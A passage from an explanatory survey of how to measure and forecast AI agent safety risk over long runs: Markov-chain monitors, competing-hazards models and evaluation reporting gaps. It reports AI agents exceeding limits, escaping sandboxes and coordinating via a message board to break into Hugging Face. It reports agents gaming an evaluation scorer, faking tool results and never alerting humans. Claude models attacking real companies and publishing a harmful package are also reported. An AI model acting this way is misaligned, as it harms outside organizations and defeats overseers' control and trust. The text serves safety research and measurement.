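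However, the longer runs were not continuations. Jia and colleagues started each scenario again from the beginning, and some results changed in the other direction. The p-value they report for the total, 0.035, is possible only if 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and six from unsafe to safe. So the net increase of 11 partly reflects chance differences between two attempts at the same scenario. For errors that build up, the reported p-value implies six changes toward unsafe and none in the other direction, which is better evidence that some failures need more time. (The set has extra scenarios of this type and of goal drift, so the total is not typical of the full test.)

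A run could also end before its limit, for instance when the agent gave a final answer. Any of the 102 runs that had ended by turn 5 were no longer at risk. If only 20 were still going, 11 failures over six turns would be a hazard of about 12.5 percent per turn, almost the same as in the first four turns. The apparent sevenfold drop could therefore come mostly from agents finishing their work.

The simulated tools log every call to a tool that the scenario forbids, so the exact turn of each of those failures is already known. Counting the runs still in progress at each turn would give a hazard for all 25,728 runs without human labeling. This method would miss unsafe behavior that involves no forbidden tool, and the tool logs and the judges don't always agree on which runs were unsafe (their agreement is about 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The same count on longer runs could show whether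 the hazard really falls after turn 4.

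## SafetyDrift: predicting violations from what the agent has already done

Someone monitoring a run in progress has to judge from the actions so far whether a violation is coming, whereas a reviewer labeling a finished run can see what happened after each action. SafetyDrift, a model from March 2026, makes the monitor's judgment by calculation. Its name refers to the way individually harmless steps can add up to a violation, as when an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the company.

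The developers collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in simulated environments, with ten tasks each in data handling, research and communication, system administration, and debugging. The runs averaged 8.3 steps.

### From actions to risk levels

SafetyDrift records how sensitive the agent's data is (five grades), how powerful its tools are (four grades, with network access the highest) and how hard its actions are to undo (three grades). Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The level can rise during a run but never fall.

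A run counts as violated once it combines sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action. Sending an email supplies the last two at once, so an agent can go straight from mild to violated. In other kinds of work, an agent can reach a high level and stay there. Here are two invented runs:

| Communication task | Level | Debugging task | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a sensitive customer file | Mild | Opens a file containing a password | Elevated |
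| Saves a summary | Mild | Runs a program | Critical |
| Emails the summary | Violated | Runs it ten more times | Critical |

### How the chain makes a forecast

SafetyDrift treats the levels as a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, not on the earlier path or the number of steps taken. The developers calculate how often agents at each level stay there or move to another level at the next step, and these proportions form a transition matrix. "Violated" is an *absorbing* state, meaning a run that enters it never leaves.

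A smaller, invented chain shows the calculation:

| From | To safe | To exposed | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exposed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that starts safe can't violate at the first step. To violate by the second, it has to become exposed and then violate, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. By the third step, it could also have violated after spending an extra step at safe (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.016) or at exposed (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018), so the total is 0.054.

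Multiplying the matrix by itself adds up all such paths. If P is the matrix, then

Pr(violation within h steps, starting from level i) = the entry of P^h in row i and the "violated" column

For this chain, the entry for a safe start is 0.02 in P², 0.054 in P³ and 0.77 in P²⁰. The hazard for a run that starts safe is zero at step 1, 2 percent at step 2 and 3.5 percent at step 3, and it later approaches 10 percent. The matrix never changes, so the rise comes entirely from what the agent has done. This is a simple form of history dependence, in which past steps affect the hazard only through the present level.

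The chain predicts both the agent's future level and the violation, so unlike the regression with one row per step, it needs no second model to make a forecast.

### Why "mild" looks riskier than "critical"

The developers estimated SafetyDrift's matrix from 2,375 moves in 285 of the runs:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
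| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

Under this matrix, the hazard for a run that starts safe rises from zero at the first step to about 9 percent at the fifth, then slowly declines toward 7 percent.

An agent at the mild level has a 46.3 percent chance of a violation within five steps. This is lower than the 50.2 percent that a constant hazard of 13 percent per step would give, because some runs move on to the elevated level, where the hazard is only 7 percent. At the critical level, the five-step risk is 29.5 percent, so in this model an agent seems to become safer by moving from mild to critical.

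The reversal comes from pooling unlike tasks. When the developers fitted separate chains, an agent at the mild level in a communication task had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was under 5 percent from any level. The next table uses the 85 percent figure and invents the rest:

| Level | Risk in communication tasks | Risk in technical tasks | Share of runs from communication tasks | Pooled risk |
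|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 85% | 2% | 53% | 46% |
| Critical | 95% | 4% | 28% | 29% |

Critical is riskier than mild in both kinds of task, but the pooled figures show the opposite, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. This can happen if the mix of tasks differs between the two states, which the rules make plausible. Communication runs tend to jump from mild to violated as soon as the agent sends something, so few of them reach critical. A debugging agent that runs programs near a password can stay at critical for the rest of the run without sending anything.

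Pooling also distorts longer forecasts. *Some Methodological Issues in the Analysis of Longitudinal Surveys* (Singer and Spilerman, 1976) describes a 1955 study in which sociologists fitted a Markov chain to workers' moves between industries from one quarter to the next. When they raised the transition matrix to higher powers to forecast 4, 8 and 11 quarters ahead, it predicted too few workers in their original industry, and the error grew with time. They proposed that some workers never moved. This is the mover-stayer model, which describes agent B.

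The same error can be large for agents. Suppose half of the runs at the mild level have a hazard of 25 percent per step, the other half have a hazard of 1 percent, and no run changes level except by a violation. The average hazard starts at 13 percent, so a single chain would predict violations in 50 percent of runs within five steps and 97 percent within 25, but the correct figures are 41 and 61 percent.

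### The one-step memory assumption

A statistical test on SafetyDrift's runs rejects the assumption that only the present level matters. One possible reason is that an agent's earlier actions affect what it does next, beyond their effect on the level. Another is that the data mix runs with different hazards. In the example with the two hazards, the average hazard among runs that have spent five more steps at mild without a violation is 6 percent instead of 13, because most of the high-hazard runs have dropped out. The time already spent at mild then helps to predict the next step, even though each run's hazard depends only on its present level.

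The two explanations call for different remedies. As Singer and Spilerman recount, the mathematician William Feller suggested modeling the career data with a chain that has a longer memory. The sociologist James Coleman objected that adding memory ignores the differences between people, and compared it to fitting increasingly complicated curves to irregular data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent runs, recommends that if a chain with one-step memory doesn't fit, the runs be divided into groups before pooling.

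That paper's simulations also show that a chain can get the timing right even when its memory assumption is wrong. The researchers generated 15 sets of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two. A test comparing predicted and actual times to success found no mismatch in any set, while a direct test for longer memory rejected the one-step chain in all 15. SafetyDrift's five-step forecasts could therefore be accurate even if its chain fails a memory test, and their accuracy wouldn't show that the chain is right.

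Using a separate chain for each kind of task moves closer to what Coleman favored, but each group may still mix tasks with different risks. On a subset of 20 tasks, five of each kind, 60 percent of Sonnet's data-handling runs ended in a violation. The figure would be the same if three of the five tasks always led to a violation and the other two never did. With about nine runs per task, the developers could check this directly.

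### Is a violation certain in the end?

The model's prediction that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation follows from how the developers built the chain, not from the data. The level never falls, the fitted chain always leaves some chance of moving closer to a violation, and there is no state for finishing the task. Any chain like this reaches "violated" with probability 1, however small the chances are. In the runs on the 20-task subset, Sonnet committed violations in 2 percent of system administration runs and 5 percent of debugging runs. The developers point out that agents normally complete their tasks and stop, so the risk over a realistic number of steps matters more.

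An earlier model in *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) includes a "finish" state. In one example, a household robot might put a fork in a microwave and turn it on. The chance that this ever happens is 4 percent at the start of the task and 34 percent once the fork is inside. Without the finish state or another place for a run to end, both figures would be 100 percent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* also uses separate final states for success and failure.

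SafetyDrift also has no data to support forecasts for long runs, because its longest run has 25 steps. The chain can produce a figure for step 200, but only by assuming that the matrix stays the same throughout. Even then, the forecast may be vague. A risk of "under 5 percent" within five steps could be just under 5 percent, which compounds to about 87 percent over 200 steps, or 0.5 percent, which compounds to about 18 percent.

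### What counts as a violation

SafetyDrift's rules depend on which tool an agent uses, not on what it sends. If an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, the run counts as a violation even if the agent first removed everything confidential. The developers acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. That rate was 100 percent on the 20-task subset, which may only mean that the agent can't complete these tasks without reading something sensitive and sending a message. An inbox agent that permanently deleted sensitive emails could be marked the same way whether or not Yue had approved the deletions.

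Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked the content as well. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three unnamed models ordinary office tasks, such as sending welcome emails to new employees using files that also contained passwords and health information. Another model then judged each run against specific criteria, for example whether any email contained an API key. On the six tasks that the Singapore institute designed, these are the results from its own test setup:

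| Model | Runs that met every safety criterion |
|---|---|
| A | 31 of 60 |
| B | 60 of 60 |
| C | 33 of 60 |

Model B took the risky steps and still got a perfect score. The judge marked a criterion as not applicable if the agent never took the action in question, and it did so in none of B's runs. SafetyDrift's rules would probably count many of these runs as violations for all three models. Real leaks were still common. On the six tasks the Korean institute designed, B met every safety criterion in only 33 of the 55 runs it completed within the limit.

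SafetyDrift also reports 19 runs with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, which had nearly the same violation rates as Sonnet, and suggests that the structure of the task matters more than the model. But if a task requires sending an email, and the rules count any email sent after opening a sensitive file as a violation, all models that complete the task will look alike, even if they differ in the way A and B do.

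### How well the monitor works

The developers used the chains to build a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk for that kind of task passes a threshold. They tested it on the remaining 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation under SafetyDrift's rules and 34 did not. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms among safe runs |
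|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (83–99) | 11.8% (5–27) |
| Keyword matching | 44.7% (30–60) | 55.9% (39–71) |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% (37–68) | 38.2% (24–55) |
| Language model judging with three steps of context | 57.9% (42–72) | 47.1% (31–63) |

SafetyDrift missed two violations and raised four false alarms. It gave an average of 3.7 steps of warning and took less than 0.01 milliseconds per step, compared with about 600 milliseconds for the language models. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 72 runs cover at most 40 tasks and runs on the same task tend to end the same way.

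Much of the monitor's success may come from knowing the kind of task. A rule that raised an alarm at the start of every communication and data-handling run, and never in technical runs, would detect 96 percent of violations and raise false alarms in 17 percent of safe runs. This estimate uses the violation rates from the 20-task subset and assumes equal numbers of each kind of task. The result is close to SafetyDrift's performance, although the rule ignores everything the agent does. Tracking the agent's actions mostly improves the timing, because the alarm comes when the agent reaches the mild level instead of at the start of the run.

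Most alarms would be false if violations were rare, as with the warning system for conversations. If 1 percent of runs contained a violation, only about 7 or 8 percent of alarms would be correct.

Later systems use more than a risk level. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) describes Recast, which reads the whole conversation so far and estimates the chance that the first violation will come at each of the next H turns, or later than that. The last category keeps the forecast from having to treat a violation as inevitable. Recast anticipated 88.3 percent of violations in tests covering seven types of risk.

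Predicting further ahead is harder, even for models that can read the full record. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict whether an agent's actions would be risky, up to six actions ahead. Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the current one. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly stable because most actions were safe, and a model could be right about those while missing the risky ones.

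SafetyDrift's results show whether the alarm comes in time, but they don't show whether acting on it prevents harm. Zhao and colleagues tested the use of forecasts to prevent harm by blocking actions whose forecast risk was too high and asking the agent to revise them. With Qwen3.5-27B on office-style computer tasks, this raised the safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100 and hardly changed task completion. But when the researchers inverted the forecasts, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, while the completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a higher safety score alone doesn't show that the forecasts were useful.

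## Runs that finish, stop or go out of bounds: the competing-hazards model and the Hugging Face incident

SafetyDrift's chain has no state for finishing a task, so it forecasts that every run will eventually contain a violation. Mohamed Aly Bouke avoids this in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (October 2026) by giving a run several ways to end, so the risk depends on how often agents finish or give up as well as how often they go out of bounds. The model helps explain an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, many of which had tasks they could not complete, broke into another company's systems.

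### Three ways for a run to end

Bouke divides a run into attempts, which can be tool calls, turns or any other unit, as long as the analyst fixes the unit in advance. At each attempt, a run that is still going either continues or ends in one of these ways:

- The agent completes the task within its approved limits (hazard s).
- The agent stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or handing it over to a person (hazard g).
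- The agent causes an effect outside its approved limits (hazard e).

If the agent tries something out of bounds and the environment blocks it, the run continues. (A monitor that can shut the run down would add a fourth ending, with its own hazard.)

Let h = s + g + e, the chance that the run ends at a given attempt in any of these ways. With constant hazards, the product rule gives a chance of (1 − h)^(t−1) × e of going out of bounds at exactly attempt t. Adding up these chances over the first K attempts gives a geometric series:

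F(K) = e + (1 − h)e + … + (1 − h)^(K−1)e = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

F(K), which statisticians call the *cumulative incidence*, is the risk per run for a budget of K attempts. As the budget grows, it approaches e/h instead of 100 percent, because some runs end in another way first. If the hazards change during the run, the same sum works with each attempt's own hazards, but it has no short formula.

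Suppose that s = 0.02, g = 0.01 and e = 0.001. If the task is impossible, s drops to zero, and if the agent never gives up, g does too. The table gives the risk of going out of bounds:

| Attempts allowed | Possible task, agent sometimes stops | Possible task, agent never stops | Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | Impossible task, agent never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
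| 100 | 3.1% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 63.2% |
| No limit | 3.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 100% |

The hazard of going out of bounds is 0.001 in every column. The last column shows agent A from the earlier worked example, whose runs had no other way to end before the budget ran out. Willingness to stop makes little difference on a possible task, because the agent usually finishes anyway. On an impossible task, an agent that is willing to stop has a 9 percent risk of going out of bounds, while one that never stops is certain to do so eventually.

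After 20 attempts, however, the four risks are almost the same. A tester who counted only the runs that go out of bounds would need roughly 12,000 runs of each kind to tell the first column from the last reliably. Counting the other endings too would take far fewer runs, because about 300 of every 1,000 runs in the first column finish within 20 attempts and about 150 stop safely, while none in the last column do either. Recording every ending therefore makes a short test much more informative about long runs, at least if the hazards stay constant.

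Short tests also understate how much safe stopping reduces risk. On impossible tasks, either doubling the stopping rate g or halving the out-of-bounds rate e reduces the long-run risk from 9.1 to 4.8 percent. Over 20 attempts, halving e reduces the risk from 1.8 to 0.9 percent, but doubling g reduces it only to 1.6 percent.

The formula also gives the largest budget that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance ε:

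K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

If ε is at least e/h, any budget is acceptable. With a tolerance of 3 percent, the agent in the first column could have 84 attempts. The limit falls to 36 if the task is impossible and to 30 if the agent also never stops. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the first agent needs no limit, but the limits in the other two cases are 72 and 51. An operator who can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible would have to use the lower limits.

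### Why finished runs are not censored

Treating runs that finish or stop safely as censored, like runs that reach their budget, overstates the risk. The Kaplan–Meier method would then estimate the risk as 1 − (1 − e)^K. For the agent in the first column, this gives 9.5 percent at 100 attempts instead of 3.1 percent. The 9.5 percent is what the risk would be if no run ever finished or stopped.

The ten inbox runs from the first section show the same error. The estimated risk over 20 steps was 64 percent when a dropped connection had cut three of them short. If those three runs had instead ended because the agent had finished sorting the inbox, we would know how all ten turned out. Five contain an unapproved deletion, so the risk would be 50 percent.

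The Aalen–Johansen estimator, the standard method for competing events, gives this answer. At each step, it multiplies the hazard of the event by the share of runs that have not yet ended in any way, then adds up the products. For the inbox runs, the products are 0.1 at step 3, 0.2 at step 6, and 0.1 each at steps 12 and 17. The method can also handle runs that really are censored.

The analyst gets the same hazard e whether or not they treat finished runs as censored. The mistake is then converting that hazard into a risk per run with a product that leaves out the other ways a run can end.

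### Trying and succeeding

Bouke splits the out-of-bounds hazard into two factors, e = a × b, where a is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds at a given attempt and b is the chance that the try succeeds. Training and instructions mostly affect a, while isolation and permissions mostly affect b. Isolation and permissions can also affect a, since an agent that meets a blocked route may try harder or give up.

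In one test that Bouke cites, a model tried prohibited actions in 82 percent of runs and carried them out in 41 percent. A run can contain several tries, so the chance that a single try succeeded was probably below one half.

A violation rate of zero may mean only that b is zero. Another study compared low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts, and found no unauthorized tool call in 840 runs. But the software blocked the prohibited tools, so no attempt could have succeeded. The agents did probe the rules more often at the highest effort.

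Other researchers held b at 1 by making sure the forbidden tools always worked. In one set of high-risk scenarios, their agents went out of bounds in 62 percent of runs, and in none after the researchers restored the original limits. The figure was 87 percent when compaction had left out the limits on what the agent was authorized to do, much as it lost Yue's instruction to wait.

### The Hugging Face incident

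In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. The setup was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting around these controls on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13.

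Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports tens of thousands of runs, many lasting several days. About 1,200 agents used a message board that one of them had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents were mostly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick it.

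The attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the right code, which they had worked out by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, but it didn't. An agent that mistakenly believes it can't pass may therefore keep going, just as an agent does when the task is truly impossible.

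Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in a training run in May. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get internet access. It failed, but while trying it left a file on a server that other agents also used. Within a week, agents were leaving notes for one another on that server.

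### Tasks that no model had solved

Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22 percent of the 898, that no model had solved, and found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Bouke uses these figures to compare the two groups of tasks. Let D be the number of tasks discussed on the board:

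share of never-solved tasks discussed = 0.93D / 198

share of solved tasks discussed = 0.07D / 700

ratio = (0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

D cancels out, so the calculation doesn't need it. (The paper prints 0.97 instead of 0.07 at one point, but its result is correct.) Because the 93 percent is rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51.

Impossible tasks could produce a very large ratio without making agents any more likely to go out of bounds at a given attempt, because agents on solvable tasks tend to finish, which leaves them less time to find the board. Suppose that agents never give up and that budgets are unlimited. The risk per run is then e/(s + e) on possible tasks and 100 percent on impossible ones, so the ratio is 47 whenever s is 46 times e, for example when e is 0.001 on every task and s is 0.046 on possible ones. A ratio of 47 therefore does not mean that agents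 on unsolved tasks had 47 times the hazard at each attempt.

The ratio also measures which tasks came up on the board, not which agents did something wrong. An agent with an impossible task has more reason to ask others about it. The tasks counted as solved may also include some impossible ones. The creators estimate that at least 269 tasks are impossible, but models had failed to solve only 198. Either the estimate is too high, or models had obtained some of the codes in ways that the tasks prohibit, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those codes.

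OpenAI also plots participation in the message board against reasoning effort. Bouke reads the chart as showing almost no participation at the three lowest of seven settings, and about 7 percent at the highest. According to OpenAI, agents allowed to work longer had more chances to probe their surroundings and find the board. A constant hazard would also produce such a rise, because cumulative incidence can only go up as the budget grows. To show that the hazard itself rose, OpenAI would need to publish how long the runs lasted at each setting and when the agents joined.

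OpenAI says its models rarely "gave up" on an ExploitGym task, which suggests that g was close to zero. Telling a person about the problem would also have counted as a safe stop. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the cheating or the attack, and none that did. Some saw it as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, but in Bouke's model a refusal isn't a safe stop if the agent keeps working on its task.

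How readily agents stop seems to vary widely. Bouke cites a test of nine models on 1,036 impossible tasks, in which the models wrongly carried on in 23.5 to 73.9 percent of cases. In a coding benchmark with impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of tasks, but on only 9 percent when it could flag a task for human review. This fits a rise in g, although the new option may also have made the model less inclined to try cheating.

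OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym could drop by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A hazard measured in one setup may therefore poorly predict the hazard in another, even for the same model and tasks.

### Agents that influenced one another

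If N agents each have a risk F of going out of bounds, and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − F)^N. If the runs may depend on one another, Bouke gives limits like the earlier ones for dependent steps:

F ≤ chance that at least one agent goes out of bounds ≤ N × F, or 1 if that is smaller

When ten agents each have a 3.2 percent risk of going out of bounds, the chance that at least one does is 28 percent if they are independent, and between 3.2 and 32 percent otherwise. The average number of agents that go out of bounds is 0.32 in every case, so if agents tend to misbehave together, incidents are less frequent but involve more agents.

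With the hazards from the first column of the table, a single agent with 1,000 attempts has a 3.2 percent risk of going out of bounds. If those attempts are split equally among ten independent agents, the chance that at least one goes out of bounds rises to 27 percent, because an agent that finishes or stops ends only its own run.

The message board made the runs strongly dependent on one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Participation was about 20 percent before one agent made a breakthrough, then climbed rapidly to over 90 percent. OpenAI describes one agent that had doubts and held back from running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

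The 533 agents were part of a single outbreak, and without the breakthrough the figure of 90 percent might have been far lower. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the margin of about 2.5 points that 533 independent agents would give. Bouke recommends estimating it by resampling whole groups of connected runs, which requires more than one group.

Tests of single agents can miss this kind of risk entirely. The limits above hold for any form of dependence, but only if F is an agent's risk when the other agents are present. METR believes the agents on the board together reached milestones that even very long-running agents would probably not have reached alone. If an attack requires the discoveries of two agents, F is zero in every test of a single agent, so NF is zero too.

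### Budgets that agents know about

Agents in the incident often knew how much of their budget was left, and this affected the risks they took. METR describes agents that recruited others to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' chance of completing their own tasks. These recruits had little budget left. Several of the experiments were attempts to find out how the scorer worked or to tamper with the target programs.

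If agents take more risks near the end, the hazard depends on the number of attempts remaining as well as on what has already happened. Suppose an agent's hazard of going out of bounds is 0.001 until its last five attempts, when it rises to 0.02, and no run ends early for any other reason. The risk over the whole run is 11 percent if the agent knows it has 20 attempts and 26 percent if it knows it has 200. A tester who saw only the 20-attempt result and assumed a constant hazard would forecast 69 percent for 200 attempts. A tester who noticed the rise at attempt 16 and assumed the hazard would stay at 0.02 would forecast 98 percent.

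The error could also go the other way if an agent that knows it has only 20 attempts doesn't start a plan that would take 100. In either case, the 20-attempt result is correct for a budget of 20, but it can't be applied to another budget without a model of how the agent responds. The late lapses in the waiting task, where the software announced the time, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bouke proposes running the same test at several budgets, telling the agent its budget in some runs and not in others.

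### What incident reports and evaluations leave out

Bouke checked whether the records of 22 incidents and 102 evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 contained the data the model requires. Each evaluation involves more than one step and measures something relevant, such as unauthorized actions or safe stopping.

| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records out-of-bounds effects or rule violations | 87 |
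| Records safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Does both of the above | 20 |
| Separates blocked tries from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Separates running out of budget from failure, at least partly | 20 |
| Releases step-by-step logs, at least partly | 26 |
| Provides everything the model needs | 0 |

In 79 of the evaluations, running out of budget counts as failure or the report mentions no distinction between the two. This can hide most of the information about longer runs. Suppose the agent in the first column of the earlier table does 1,000 runs with a budget of 20 attempts each. About 301 finish the task, 15 go out of bounds and 684 do neither. If all 684 had stopped safely, a larger budget would leave the risk at 1.5 percent. If all 684 were still going, the long-run risk would be 4.8 percent. In fact 151 have stopped and 533 are still going, so the correct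 figure is 3.2 percent, but it can't be calculated from a report that only lists 684 failures.

Ninety evaluations, many of them also in the previous group, don't report whether the agent knows its budget. The evaluations use 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute, so their hazards often wouldn't be comparable. The 840-run study of reasoning effort comes closest to meeting all the requirements. It publishes its logs, separates running out of budget from failure and records blocked tries, but it doesn't record safe stops.

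In six of the incidents, the agent could not complete its task within its limits, and in nine others it is unclear from the reports whether it could. The agents carried on instead of stopping in 13 incidents, and in five others it is unclear whether they did. In one of the remaining incidents, an early version of Claude tried to abort its task but the command didn't work, which shows that stopping depends on a working exit as well as on the agent's behavior.

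The environment let an out-of-bounds effect happen in 20 of the 22 incidents. Bouke takes this as a sign that permissive environments often contribute to loss of control, which may well be true. But an attempt that the environment blocks is much less likely to become a published incident, so most incidents in the sample would involve permissive environments anyway. Similarly, we can't tell from the six impossible tasks how much such tasks raise the risk, because we don't know how many agents had impossible tasks and did nothing wrong.

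Bouke's proposed reporting standard follows from these gaps. An evaluation should:

- state its unit of attempt, its budget and whether the agent knows the budget;
- count safe stops and runs that reach the budget separately from failures;
- record blocked tries as well as successful ones;
- publish step-by-step logs, or at least the number of each kind of event at each attempt.

An incident report should include whether the agent could have completed the task within its limits, whether it had a way to stop and used it, and what allowed the out-of-bounds effect. It should also include the number of agents, any channel they shared, and the dates when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed.

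The reports on the Hugging Face incident cover most of this second list, but no one can estimate a hazard from them. METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from agents that had used the message board, and OpenAI withheld some details of the number of runs and their budgets. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. METR could not find out why, so an analyst can't be sure whether to treat those runs as censored. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contain tool results that the agents faked, although METR found only small tests of this.

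Bouke, the audit's sole author, designed both the model and the questions, so the questions naturally favor what the model needs. A second coder, who had not seen the first set of answers, agreed on how agents had stopped in 77 percent of incidents, but on whether the task was possible in only 55 percent. Most of those disagreements were about whether to infer an answer or record "unknown", so the count of six impossible tasks is uncertain. Agreement on the evaluations was also moderate. Depending on how the doubtful cases are resolved, between 79 and 90 evaluations fail to separate running out of budget from failure, and between 26 and 38 record safe stopping as its own outcome. No evaluation meets every condition, even on the most generous reading. Bouke has written software to estimate the hazards from suitable logs and checked that it works in a trial with a small model, but has not yet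 used it to estimate s, g and e for a real agent.

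## Four Claude incidents: harm after hundreds of steps

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published how far into each run the model first went out of bounds for three of its own incidents. The reports on the Hugging Face incident don't include these timings. Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model got into real organizations' systems during a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth and published a much fuller analysis of the first three. The four incidents involve seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

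In every test, the agent had to find secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The prompt set no limits on where the agent could look. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is standard in such tests.

### When each run went wrong

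Anthropic numbers the actions in each run, so a step here is one action. The research model in the table is unreleased and about as capable as Mythos 5.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the real internet | 30 | Between 486 and 597 | By 1,816 |
| Settles on a harmful course | 60–69 | 740–767 | 1,816–1,838 |
| First harmful act against outsiders | About 1,400 | From 772 | 1,816–1,838 |
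| Stops attacking a target because it is real | Never | 1,238 | Never |
| Last action in the timeline | 1,881 | 1,329 | 2,074 |

In all three runs the first harm to outsiders came after more than 700 actions, but for quite different reasons.

By action 69, Mythos 5 had planned to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for a simulated employee of the target company to install it. It then spent more than 1,300 actions trying to open an account, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. The harm came late because registering was difficult, not because the agent changed late in the run. If opening an account had taken 20 actions, the harm would have come at around action 100. In Bouke's terms, the agent was trying to go out of bounds almost from the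 start, but for a long time its attempts had little chance of success.

The research model worked on its assigned target until the test software shut it down, as it did with every target after 24 hours. At action 486, the model discovered that the target was gone. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was a replica, and began attacking neighboring machines that it took for other competitors' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one. The shutdown depended on elapsed time rather than the number of actions, so a faster agent would have completed more than 486 actions before losing its target. A regression with one row per step could account for this with a column for whether the target was still reachable.

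Opus 4.7 attacked the correct target for 1,807 actions without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Within 100 actions it had downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company. Anthropic gives a timeline only for the run with the most aggressive actions.

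The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, has no full timeline. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and couldn't, and later broke into another organization's machine. Excerpts from its reasoning show that it was considering outside machines by action 904.

### What shorter tests would have recorded

For the three runs with a timeline, the table lists the models that would already have had the event if a tester had stopped each run after 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 actions.

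| Event | 100 actions | 500 actions | 1,000 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the real internet | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, possibly the research model | Mythos 5, research model | All three |
| Settles on a harmful course | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, research model | All three |
| Harmful act against outsiders | None | None | Research model | All three |
| Stops because the target is real | None | None | None | Research model |

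If the event is defined as a harmful act, all three models pass a 500-action test. Only the research model fails a 1,000-action test, so it looks like the worst of the three. By 2,000 actions, it is the only one to have stopped attacking a target because the target was real. A longer test can therefore reverse the ranking of models as well as find more failures.

If the model times the decision to act instead of the harmful act, the event for Mythos 5 occurs within 100 actions, about 1,300 actions before anyone outside was harmed. As with the leaked price list, the decision can be dated only because the agent wrote down its plan. Timing the decision doesn't give a similarly early date for Opus 4.7, because it found the real company and attacked it almost at once.

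The table assumes that a run limited to 500 actions would have gone like the first 500 actions of these runs, but this may not hold if the agent knows its limit.

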